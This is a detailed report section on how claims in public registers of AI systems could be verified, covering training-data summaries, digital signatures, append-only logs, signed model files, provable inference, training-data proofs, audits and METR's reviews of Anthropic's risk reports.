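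The summaries' grades have improved much less than their numbers. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, six have an A or A+ for transparency, and they come from four fairly small developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no grade above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

Almost all the faults that AI Accountability Lab describes are omissions or vague wording. The template asks which web domains a provider has copied text from, but by August no provider had named specific sites. Many said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, and each version contains different pages. A newspaper can't tell from such an answer whether a model learned from its articles. Other answers sounded informative but were vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure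 to filter out illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day.

None of this proves that a summary is false. Outsiders could hardly prove it, because the training data are secret, and the researchers graded only the documents. A provider that invented a plausible list of datasets could therefore get an A, while one that honestly wrote "we don't know where some of this came from" might lose points for clarity. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a different objection, that even a good list of contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shape an AI system.

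On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer after a second request risks a fine.

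### What carries over to an AI register

Every comparison that exposed a false statement needed a second source. The equivalent sources are weaker for a tool like the recruitment software that "organises job applications".

| Precedent | Second source | Nearest equivalent for recruitment software |
|---|---|---|
| P3P | The site's written privacy policy | Instructions for use, which only high-risk entries must include, and advertising |
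| Privacy labels | Data that the app sent | The scores that the software gives applicants, if an employer or the provider allows a test |
| DSA database | The platform's own periodic report | Entries by public authorities that use the software, but none by private employers |
| Training-content summaries | None | None, unless the provider opens its data |

Advertising may prove the most useful of these. A company that tells the register its software "organises job applications" will probably tell employers that it finds them the best candidates, and anyone can compare the two descriptions.

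App developers published wrong labels because they didn't understand software they had bought. AI disclosures face almost the same problem. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on a large company's language model depends on what that company discloses. If the model's training summary lists no websites and no version of Common Crawl, even an honest firm can't describe the training data any better. Such errors spread to every customer of the same supplier, so a regulator could correct many entries at once by getting one supplier to improve its documents.

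P3P and Apple's labels both treat a company's list as complete, a rule that an AI register could copy. Leaving something out then amounts to denying it, so a tester who finds the missing item has caught a false statement. In RDF, a missing statement doesn't imply that the statement is false. The Commission could, for example, define the country field for high-risk systems as a full list, and a customer in an unlisted country would then be proof of an error. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly recommend that providers say explicitly in their training summaries when a question doesn't apply to them.

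The AI Act mostly lacks the incentive that spoiled P3P. No program admits or blocks AI systems based on their entries in the EU database. The closest equivalent is the rule that public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. This rewards companies for having an entry, much as Internet Explorer rewarded websites for having a code. The danger would grow if governments or large employers bought software that automatically filtered products by, for example, the condition claimed for an exemption or an "error rate" field. Companies would then have a reason to find out which values pass, and consultants to publish them.

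The methods that worked on the DSA database mostly don't carry over to a register of AI systems. YouTube normally filed about 113,000 statements a day, so the 732,000 decisions dated 5 October 2023 immediately looked suspicious. Almost all of them disabled ads, and YouTube said people had made those decisions. A provider of recruitment software will file one entry and occasionally change it, which leaves no pattern to study. Searching for copied text would still work, as it did with the O'Reilly string. But many providers of low-risk systems could legitimately use the same few words from the Act, so a match would be weaker evidence than it was in P3P.

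Enforcement seems to have had much more effect on whether companies published training summaries than on what they wrote in them. The number of summaries rose from five to 39 in the seven months leading up to and just after the AI Office gained its powers, and most of the new ones were mediocre. This would make sense if companies believe the Office will notice a missing summary sooner than a vague one. The same is likely to happen with the EU database in 2027, because an authority can find that an entry is missing by searching for the product's name, but it needs somebody who has seen the software rank people to show that "organises job applications" is misleading.

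## What do digital signatures and provenance records add?

Even if a former employee shows that "organises job applications" is misleading, the company may deny writing those words, or may have replaced them the day before. Digital signatures and provenance records help to establish who made a statement, when, and whether anyone has changed it since, but they don't show whether it is true.

AIEduX claims that it trained Proctify on recordings of 30,000 students, when it used only 300. Existing tools cannot stop it from signing this false figure, but they can prevent or expose four other dishonest acts. A competitor could file an entry in AIEduX's name (impersonation). After a complaint, AIEduX could change the figure to 300 without telling anyone (silent revision) or insist that it never entered 30,000 (denial). It could also give an inspector a better model than the one it sells (substitution).

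### Signing an entry step by step

A digital signature depends on two linked keys, which are very long numbers. AIEduX keeps its private key secret and publishes its public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from a piece of data. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches exactly that data. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check.

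Signing RDF is awkward because the same statements can be written in many ways. One program might list Proctify's title before its provider and another might list it after, which changes the data but not the meaning. The signer and the reader therefore need to agree on a standard form. W3C's *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0* (2023) compares converting data to that form to sorting a meeting's attendance list by family name and rewriting it with one name per line.

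Signing and checking an entry takes four steps:

1. AIEduX's software puts the entry into standard form, with one statement per line, every abbreviated name written out in full and the lines sorted.
2. The software computes a hash of the result, which is a short code like a checksum. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the entry is.
3. It signs the hash with AIEduX's private key and publishes the signature with the entry.
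4. After harvesting, a portal puts its own copy into standard form, computes the hash again and uses AIEduX's public key to check the signature against it.

*RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) defines a standard form for RDF datasets, and W3C's *Data Integrity EdDSA Cryptosuites v1.0* (2024) combines that form with hashing and a widely used type of digital signature.

Things without names make the first step difficult. Suppose the entry gives Proctify's contact point as an unnamed thing with an email address. One program might label it `_:b0` and another `_:x7`. Longley's algorithm ignores these labels and computes a hash from the statements in which the thing appears. If two unnamed things have identical statements, the algorithm also looks at what they are connected to. It then gives out labels of its own:

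```
ex:proctify  dct:title          "Proctify"@en .
ex:proctify  dcat:contactPoint  _:c14n0 .
_:c14n0      vcard:hasEmail     ex:helpdesk-email .
```

Someone could deliberately construct an entry with so many similar unnamed things that the algorithm would run almost forever, so Longley allows software to give up on such entries. A more ordinary problem is that RDF treats the language tags "en-GB" and "en-gb" as equal, but they can produce different hashes, so Longley advises communities to agree on lower case.

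Harvesting would break many signatures, because portals add identifiers and translations to the entries they copy. These changes are legitimate, but the signature check would fail as if somebody had tampered with the entry. To keep signatures valid, a portal would have to store the signed original unchanged and its own additions separately.

A signature also covers only the statements that AIEduX signed. If Proctify's entry links to a separate entry for the training data, the signature protects the link but not that entry's contents. AIEduX could change the number of students listed in the training data entry, and the signature on Proctify's entry would still be valid. To prevent this, the signed entry can include a hash of the linked one.

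Signatures stop impersonation only if readers know whose key they are using. A competitor can create a pair of keys in a second and label them "AIEduX". Readers therefore need a certificate from an organisation that has checked the company's identity. EU law provides for a qualified electronic seal, a signature for organisations that comes with such a certificate. If AIEduX seals its entry, it can hardly deny having made it unless it claims that somebody stole its key. But a signature alone doesn't stop AIEduX from silently revising the entry, because it can delete the old version and publish a new one with the figure 300 and a valid seal.

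### Verifiable Credentials

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), which W3C adopted in May 2025, defines a standard package for signed statements. It works like a diploma that a university issues and signs, a graduate keeps, and an employer checks. The package contains the issuer's claims, details such as the period of validity, and usually the signature. The issuer can also include a way to check the credential's status, so an employer can find out whether the university has withdrawn the degree.

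A successful check establishes that the credential is authentic and current. But Sporny and colleagues note, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The reader must still decide whether to rely on this issuer for this claim. They call that decision "validation" and leave the method to each reader. The term is confusing in a catalogue, where it also means testing an entry's format.

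In a register, credentials would be most useful for statements made by someone other than the provider. If notified bodies issued credentials instead of the certificates that some providers must scan and upload, software could detect forgeries and check whether a body had withdrawn its approval. Auditors could sign their findings in the same way. A credential that AIEduX issued about its own training data would stop others from impersonating it, but would give readers no more reason to believe the figure of 30,000.

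### "The provider states X"

The Proctify entry presents its statements as plain facts. Golpayegani and colleagues include a property for the provider, but it identifies the company that supplies Proctify, not the author of the entry. The line about training data, for example, has no stated source:

```
ex:behaviour-model  airo:hasTrainingData  ex:behaviour-data .
```

A catalogue that publishes this line appears to vouch for it. With two lines, the catalogue can attribute the statement to AIEduX instead:

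```
ex:claim-1  { ex:behaviour-model  airo:hasTrainingData  ex:behaviour-data }
ex:claim-1  prov:wasAttributedTo  ex:aiedux .
```

The braces create a named graph, a set of statements with its own name. The second line describes that set using PROV-O, W3C's vocabulary for provenance.

Carroll, Bizer and colleagues (2005), in *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust*, proposed named graphs because RDF lacked a good way to describe sets of statements. They regarded published graphs as "claims by the information providers, rather than facts". They distinguished between asserting a graph (endorsing it as true) and quoting it (passing it on without comment). This distinction suits harvesting, where AIEduX would assert its entry and a portal would quote it.

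Named graphs also keep conflicting statements apart. Suppose an inspector reports that a dataset contains 300 students, but another description gives a different number. If a catalogue merged the two descriptions, readers would see both numbers without knowing who supplied each. With named graphs, readers can choose which sources to accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest rules for this, such as accepting only what five independent sources have stated, or ignoring whatever a vendor says about its competitors.

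However, an attribution can itself be false. A competitor could publish the same two lines with a false claim inside the braces, and software that accepted every attribution would treat the claim as AIEduX's. Carroll and colleagues therefore combine named graphs with signatures, so that a reader can check that AIEduX approved both the claim and its attribution. This stops others from impersonating AIEduX and makes it difficult for AIEduX to deny its own claims. It also stops a catalogue from presenting a company's claim as the catalogue's own finding, which may be the more common problem and is usually unintentional.

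### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Silent revision is harder if every version is copied into an append-only log, a list that people can add to but not change. Certificate Transparency already keeps such logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design mainly for software, but it works for signed statements of any kind.

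AIEduX would sign its entry and send it to the log's operator. The operator checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the entry to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the entry and the receipt can later confirm, even offline, that the entry is in the log.

In the type of log that Birkholz and colleagues use as their example, the operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains for the whole log. Suppose AIEduX's entry is the last of eight. Its receipt contains three hashes: one for the seventh entry, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the first four together. A reader hashes AIEduX's entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. The final hash matches the one for the whole log only if the log contains the entry unchanged. In a log of a million entries, each receipt would need only about 20 hashes.

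If AIEduX later registers the figure 300, both versions remain in the log with the times the operator added them. A company can still make honest corrections, since it can explain why it changed a number. If the operator altered the old version, the hash of the whole log would no longer match the receipts that readers had kept.

The log can also expose a company that shows different versions to different readers. AIEduX might give universities a figure of 30,000 and a regulator a figure of 300. If both insist on a receipt, both versions must be in the log, where anyone with access can find them. A dishonest operator could keep a separate log for each audience, but the two logs would have different overall hashes. Readers would discover this only by comparing those hashes.

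Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement in a log proves only that an issuer produced it, and that issuers can make false statements. Because a company can also choose which of its statements to register, they advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. In a public register of AI systems, an entry would then count as filed only once it is in the log. The recorded time shows when the log's operator added the statement, not when AIEduX wrote it or learned that it was false.

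An operator can log only the hashes of confidential statements. This might suit the restricted section of the EU database. A public log of hashes could later prove that nobody had altered the entry for a police system, without revealing its contents. But nobody can turn a hash back into text. If the only full copy disappears, the log proves only that some statement existed, so an independent party should keep the text as well.

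The prospect of later liability can encourage honest reporting only if somebody keeps the original entry. A log with full copies makes this certain enough for a company's lawyers to take into account. Of all these tools, such a log probably does the most to encourage honesty, although somebody still has to find out how many students AIEduX recorded.

### Signed model files

Companies can sign the model itself as well as its description. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) introduced a standard format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). NVIDIA, which signs each version of its models this way, explains that the signer lists a hash for every file and then signs the list. The list covers the model's weights (its learned numbers), its configuration, and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. This matters because someone could change how a model behaves by replacing one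 of the smaller files.

According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software first checks the signature, then rehashes the files and compares them with the list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user must also specify whose signature to expect. That step is essential because OpenSSF lets signers create their own certificates, and anyone can put AIEduX's name on one. If signers use Sigstore, a free signing service, an append-only log also records each signing.

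If AIEduX included a hash of the signed list in its register entry, the entry would describe one exact set of files. An inspector, or a university that had installed Proctify on its own computers, would notice if they had received a different model. This stops substitution wherever somebody can obtain the files in use.

It doesn't help if AIEduX runs the model on its own servers. In an individual proposal to the IETF, Sharif lists the risk that online providers switch to weaker models without telling customers. He suggests signing every output together with details of the model that produced it. But the provider would control the software that signs the outputs, so a dishonest provider could attach the details of the better model.

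A signature also doesn't make a model safe, since the signed file may be a harmful one that its author intended to publish. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) explains that people can't find malicious code by looking at a model's weights, because it shows up only when the model runs.

OpenSSF is extending its format to datasets, which would partly help with the false claim about students. AIEduX could publish a signed hash of its training data without revealing the recordings. If an inspector later demanded the data, AIEduX couldn't buy 30,000 recordings and present them as the original set. However, the hash doesn't prove that the model was trained on that data. AIEduX could have hashed a folder of 30,000 recordings at the start and trained the model on only 300 of them.

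The team behind the signing software also plans to let signatures cover model cards, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, aims for "tamper-proof" metadata records. This would help readers confirm that a model card came from the developer and belongs to the model they downloaded. But a tamper-proof card can still contain its author's errors and exaggerations.

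### The EU's product passport registry

The EU has recently combined several of these tools in one official registry. Its laws require digital passports, electronic records about individual products or models, for goods such as batteries and toys. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026) sets the rules for registering them. According to *DPP Registry*, a page from Slovenia's chamber of commerce (GZS), the registry was due to go live on 20 July 2026.

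Before it can register anything, a company must prove its identity, usually with a qualified electronic seal, and it must do so again at least every three years. The Commission then runs automatic checks on each passport. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

| What the registry checks | What it checks against | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The company's identity | An electronic seal or similar official proof | A false statement by the real company |
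| Required data, formats and permitted values | The data model for that kind of product | A wrong figure in the right format |
| The data entered in the registry | The company's own passport | The same false figure in both |
| The customs code | The range allowed for that kind of product | A wrong code within the range |
| The link to a backup copy | The service that stores the backup | An exact backup of a false passport |

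After registration, the company can download a proof, sealed by the registry, that contains the time and a hash of the passport. The Commission must also time-stamp every update and record it in a log that nobody can alter. Together, these measures make impersonation difficult and unannounced changes detectable.

Unlike a SCITT log, this log can't be checked by the public, though national authorities can obtain it for investigations and audits. Outsiders have to trust the Commission, which is reasonable, since it has little to gain from helping a battery maker rewrite its history. By default, the registry deletes a registration after ten years, so the registration may be gone by the time someone files a very late lawsuit.

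Under the regulation, market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking the "substantive correctness" of the data, and passing the automatic checks doesn't prove that a product complies with the law. The company remains responsible for accuracy even if it pays somebody else to file the passport. The Commission must use DCAT-AP to describe the data models in the registry. This helps people find the right form but doesn't affect what companies enter.

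The Commission will also run the AI database, and could copy the identity check, time stamps and version history without asking providers for any new information about their systems. The recruitment company could still enter "organises job applications", but it could no longer deny writing the phrase or replace it unnoticed after a former employee complained.

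## How could an entry be checked against the AI system itself?

An entry can have a valid seal, a time stamp and a full version history and still be false. To check whether it is true, somebody has to compare it with the system it describes. What they need for the comparison depends on the kind of claim, as these examples show for Proctify, the invented exam supervisor, and the recruitment software.

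| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who could get the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proctify is right 98% of the time | A new test with known answers | Anybody who can use the product |
| AIEduX trained it on 30,000 students | The recordings, and proof that the model learned from them | Somebody with access inside the company |
| Customers get the model that the inspector tested | A proof attached to the model's output | Anybody, if the provider cooperates |
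| The software only "organises job applications" | Sales material, a demonstration, employers' records | Inspectors, customers, former employees |

### Repeating a performance test

Performance is the easiest of these claims to check. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, relied on a repeated test in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text. Workado advertised over 98% accuracy for all types of AI text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing found about 53% accuracy on non-academic AI text, little better than chance.

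The FTC also alleged that the company had misdescribed its training data. The company advertised a detector trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material, but allegedly used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech, 2025). A detector trained only on academic writing will probably fail on the marketing text that Workado's customers submitted, so a poor test result can give an authority a reason to ask about training data, even though it doesn't prove what the data were.

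A small test is enough to reveal an exaggeration this large. A detector that is 98% accurate makes about two mistakes in 100 texts, rather than 47. Telling 98% from 95% takes a larger test, because in 100 texts luck could easily account for the difference between two mistakes and five. With 1,000 texts, the difference between 20 mistakes and 50 would be clear.

A fair test also requires the entry to state what the accuracy figure refers to. A tester can check a claim of "98% on academic abstracts", but if the entry says only "98% accurate", the company can reply that the tester used the wrong kind of text.

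Under the settlement, Workado may make claims about its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. An authority then only has to show that the company had no good evidence for a figure, which is much easier than proving the figure wrong. A register could apply the same rule by requiring a link to a test report beside every accuracy figure.

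The consequences for Workado were fairly mild. According to the FTC, the company must email eligible customers about the settlement and submit four yearly compliance reports. The order imposes no fine, and CyberScoop notes that Workado didn't formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

Proctify would be harder to test than a text detector. Testers would have to recruit volunteers for mock exams and ask some of them to cheat. They would also have to include people who look away from the screen or wear glasses, because testing only calm, well-lit students could miss the false accusations that matter most.

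### Proving which model gave an answer

A provider that runs its model on its own servers could give testers a better model than its customers get. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a prototype called FlashProve to prevent this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to one model by publishing data computed from the model's weights, then gives a mathematical proof that this model produced each response. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

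The main obstacle is cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures for a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | about 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | 72 to 94 times the computing of ordinary use |
| Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) | about 17 seconds |

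Few providers would pay that for every response, but an inspector could pose as a customer and later demand proofs for a random selection of responses. A provider that had used a cheaper model couldn't produce them. Proving one response in 1,000 would raise a provider's computing costs by only about 7%.

FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. FlashProve also covers only the model. The threshold at which Proctify reports a student is a setting in the software around the model, so AIEduX could lower the threshold for customers without affecting any proof.

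### Verifying training data

Nobody can tell from Proctify's verdicts whether it learned from 300 students or 30,000. An inspector with access to AIEduX could start by asking for the recordings and counting the students. The count would be enough if there were only 300, but if there were 30,000, the inspector would still need to know whether the model had learned from all of them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and develops ways for a developer to convince a checker which data produced a model. One method relies on models temporarily fitting examples unusually well just after seeing them. AIEduX would hand over copies of the model saved at various stages of training, with a list of the recordings in the order it used them. Each copy should do better on the recordings used just before it was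 saved than on those later in the list. If 29,700 recordings never show this effect, the model probably didn't learn from them.

In another method, the developer commits to a random seed before training begins. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Committing to it early prevents the developer from later searching for a seed that makes a false account look plausible. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on an earlier approach called proof of learning.

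However, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the method doesn't work if the developer doesn't know all the data before training. This excludes systems that keep learning from new data, such as the energy forecasting system that trains every day. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Developers of the most capable models now use reinforcement learning heavily.

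An alternative is membership inference, in which a tester looks at how a finished model responds to a particular example and infers whether that example was in its training data. A university that suspected AIEduX of using its students' recordings without permission could test the model on those recordings. The method would be less useful for checking the false figure of 30,000, because the tester would need the recordings that AIEduX claims to have used. Showing that a developer did not use certain data is a separate problem that researchers cannot yet solve reliably.

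More recent tools have mostly made it easier to check a model after training. FlashProve, for example, can prove that a particular model produced an answer, but not what data that model was trained on. For now, verifying training data for a register requires inspectors who can see the data and the company's training records.

### Audits in secure hardware

When an auditor tests AIEduX's model, the company doesn't want the auditor to copy it, and the auditor doesn't want the company to see the test questions, because AIEduX could train the next version on them. To protect both the model and the questions, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory.

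For an audit, the auditor and the provider load the model, the test program and the test data into the secure hardware. The hardware runs the test and produces a signed record of what it ran and the result, which goes into a public registry. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. The researchers showed that this was feasible by running typical tests on Llama 3.1, another open model from Meta.

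If AIEduX linked its entry to such a record, software could confirm that an identified model had achieved a particular score on an identified test. Validation alone can't confirm any performance claim. The method should also require far less computation than FlashProve because the hardware runs the model almost normally instead of producing a mathematical proof.

In return, readers have to trust the maker of the hardware, and the provider has to run its public service on the same kind of hardware for customers to be able to check it. The quality of the test matters just as much. If none of the mock exams includes a student with glasses, the record will still prove that AIEduX passed the test, even though the test missed the problem.

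### Checking purpose and actual use

A demonstration can show that recruitment software ranks applicants, but the company could reply that it never intended customers to use that function. The AI Act limits this excuse because it defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider has written in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If the company promises "your ten best candidates" in a brochure, that is direct evidence of the purpose, and an inspector could compare it with the database entry in a few minutes.

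Actual use is harder to observe because it happens at the customer's office. Inspectors could ask employers for records and check whether recruiters ever open the lowest-scoring applications. If they don't, the software is in effect rejecting people, whatever purpose its entry lists.

Inspectors can't visit every employer, so they depend on complaints. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and applicants can ask for an explanation of the decision. If the company has wrongly exempted its software, employers will probably assume that these duties don't apply, so the applicants affected are less likely to discover the false exemption. Competitors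 and former employees, who know what the software does, may be better sources.

### What a notified body may ask for

A notified body can check much more than a customer can, though only a small group of high-risk systems needs one. Annex VII of the AI Act allows the body to go further if the provider's documents don't settle the matter:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, if necessary by remote connection.
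3. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters.

Anyone with access to the datasets could expose AIEduX's false figure. But providers of exam supervision software can generally assess their own products, so a notified body would probably never see the recordings.

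The notified body also carries out periodic audits and may test a certified system again. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For systems listed in Annex III, a certificate lasts at most four years unless the body renews it after a new assessment. Since the requirements for these systems don't apply until December 2027, nobody knows yet how often notified bodies will do more than read documents.

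The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, but the provider usually chooses and pays the body. A body that regularly demands access to models may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent review of Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can find with access to a company's internal information. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research. The company said that AI had sped up its own work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher.

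METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, read the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

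Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2. The company also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was defensible. But the statement gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was to 2. A register with a yes-or-no field for whether AI had doubled the pace of research would have had the same problem, because "no" would have been a reasonable answer. A field for the estimate and its range would have been much more informative.

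The review was part of a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model.

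METR compared Anthropic's public statements with the company's internal records and didn't ask to use the unreleased models. This was enough to show that the public statements were less informative than the records, but METR might not have noticed if the records had been wrong.

Evaluators can find some faults with much less access. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, using the report and some additional material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to show this.

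### Independence, secrecy and cost

An auditor needs the company's cooperation but must be willing to contradict the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to evaluate again, which is a subtler source of pressure.

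The terms of access also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't remove anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers still benefit from knowing about a veto, because a company that uses one might leave no trace of the review.

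For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether that information was important. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and publishing the evidence might have caused the harm that the assessment was about. But the removal means that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence.

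On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the findings. A company can therefore keep this promise by signing a contract. If a register had a field for whether a company has an outside auditor, all six could truthfully answer "yes" in January even if no auditor had examined anything.

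The work involved limits how many entries anyone can check in depth. METR's eleven weeks on one company amounted to more than half a year of work for one person. At that rate, checking 2,000 entries would occupy more than 1,000 people for a year. Most systems in a register are simpler than a leading laboratory's research, and a test like the one in the Workado case takes far less work. But such tests mainly cover performance, so checking claims about training data would still require access that takes much more work.

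### How a catalogue could carry the results

A reader who finds Proctify in a catalogue should also find what testers learned about it. W3C's Data Quality Vocabulary (DQV), published in 2016, has a class for this called Quality Certificate. W3C designed it mainly for datasets, but a certificate could equally point to an AI system:

```
ex:proctify
    dqv:hasQualityAnnotation  ex:proctify-test .

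ex:proctify-test
    a               dqv:QualityCertificate ;
    oa:hasTarget    ex:proctify ;
    oa:hasBody      ex:test-report ;
    oa:motivatedBy  dqv:qualityAssessment ;
    dct:creator     ex:testing-lab ;
    dct:created     "2026-11-20"^^xsd:date .
```

The first group links the system to the certificate. In the second group, the target is what the laboratory tested and the body is the laboratory's report. The next line gives the annotation's purpose, which is to assess quality. The last two lines identify the laboratory and the date. The laboratory should sign the certificate, since AIEduX could otherwise write these lines itself.

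The register's staff may also want to add a remark without changing the provider's words. The Catalogue Record is a good place for it, because it describes the entry and not the system:

```
ex:proctify-record
    a                  dcat:CatalogRecord ;
    foaf:primaryTopic  ex:proctify ;
    dct:modified       "2026-12-01"^^xsd:date ;
    dct:description    "Inspectors found recordings of 300 students, not 30,000"@en .
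```

Both additions have a weakness. The certificate belongs to Proctify as a whole, so readers might think the laboratory checked the training data when it only ran mock exams. The remark is precise, but it is free text, so a program can't easily find every entry with a disputed claim.

A status for each field would solve both problems. The register could use three values: "stated" if only the provider supports the claim, "tested" if an independent party has checked it and got a matching result, and "disputed" if there is evidence against it.

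| Field | AIEduX's claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Italy | stated | none |
| Accuracy | 98% | tested | 1,000 mock exams with version 2.1, in November 2026 |
| Training data | 30,000 students | disputed | inspectors' report |

In RDF, the register could put each claim in its own named graph and attach the status to that graph:

```
ex:claim-1  { ex:behaviour-data  dct:description  "Recordings of 30,000 students"@en }
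ex:claim-1  prov:wasAttributedTo  ex:aiedux ;
            ex:status             ex:disputed ;
            ex:evidence           ex:inspection-report .
```

The properties for status and evidence are invented, because DCAT-AP and AICat have none for this purpose. A portal that harvested the entry might drop them if its profile didn't include them, and its readers would then see the figure of 30,000 without the warning.

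The register would have to control who can change a status. If any competitor could mark a claim as disputed, companies would do so to damage each other. The register could require complainants to identify themselves and submit evidence, and give the provider a few weeks to reply. It should also show the status of every field, including the unchecked ones, because readers might assume that somebody had approved an unlabelled field. At first, nearly all the labels would be "stated", which would accurately show that few fields had been checked.

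Providers could still choose which tests to reveal. AIEduX might pay three laboratories and submit only the best result. To prevent this, the register could accept a test only if the laboratory had announced it in the catalogue before starting. Everyone could then see that the other two tests had been announced but had no results.

A "tested" label also needs to expire. If AIEduX replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2, software could change the label back to "stated", but only if the entry includes a version number, which Annex VIII doesn't specifically ask for. A result can also become outdated when the product stays the same. Workado's detector could get worse whenever another company releases a model that writes differently, and Proctify could get worse when students find a new way to cheat. A time limit of perhaps a year would deal with such cases, though it would be too long for the fastest-moving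 developers. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, for example, came out on 5 November.

### Random audits

If authorities check only the entries that look suspicious, they can't tell how accurate the rest are. Suppose an authority draws 100 entries at random from a register of 2,000, checks them thoroughly and finds errors in 12. It can then estimate that between 6% and 18% of all entries contain an error of the kind the checks can detect. Quality scores based on validation can't provide this estimate. Random selection also means that a company can't avoid a check by leaving out words that attract attention.

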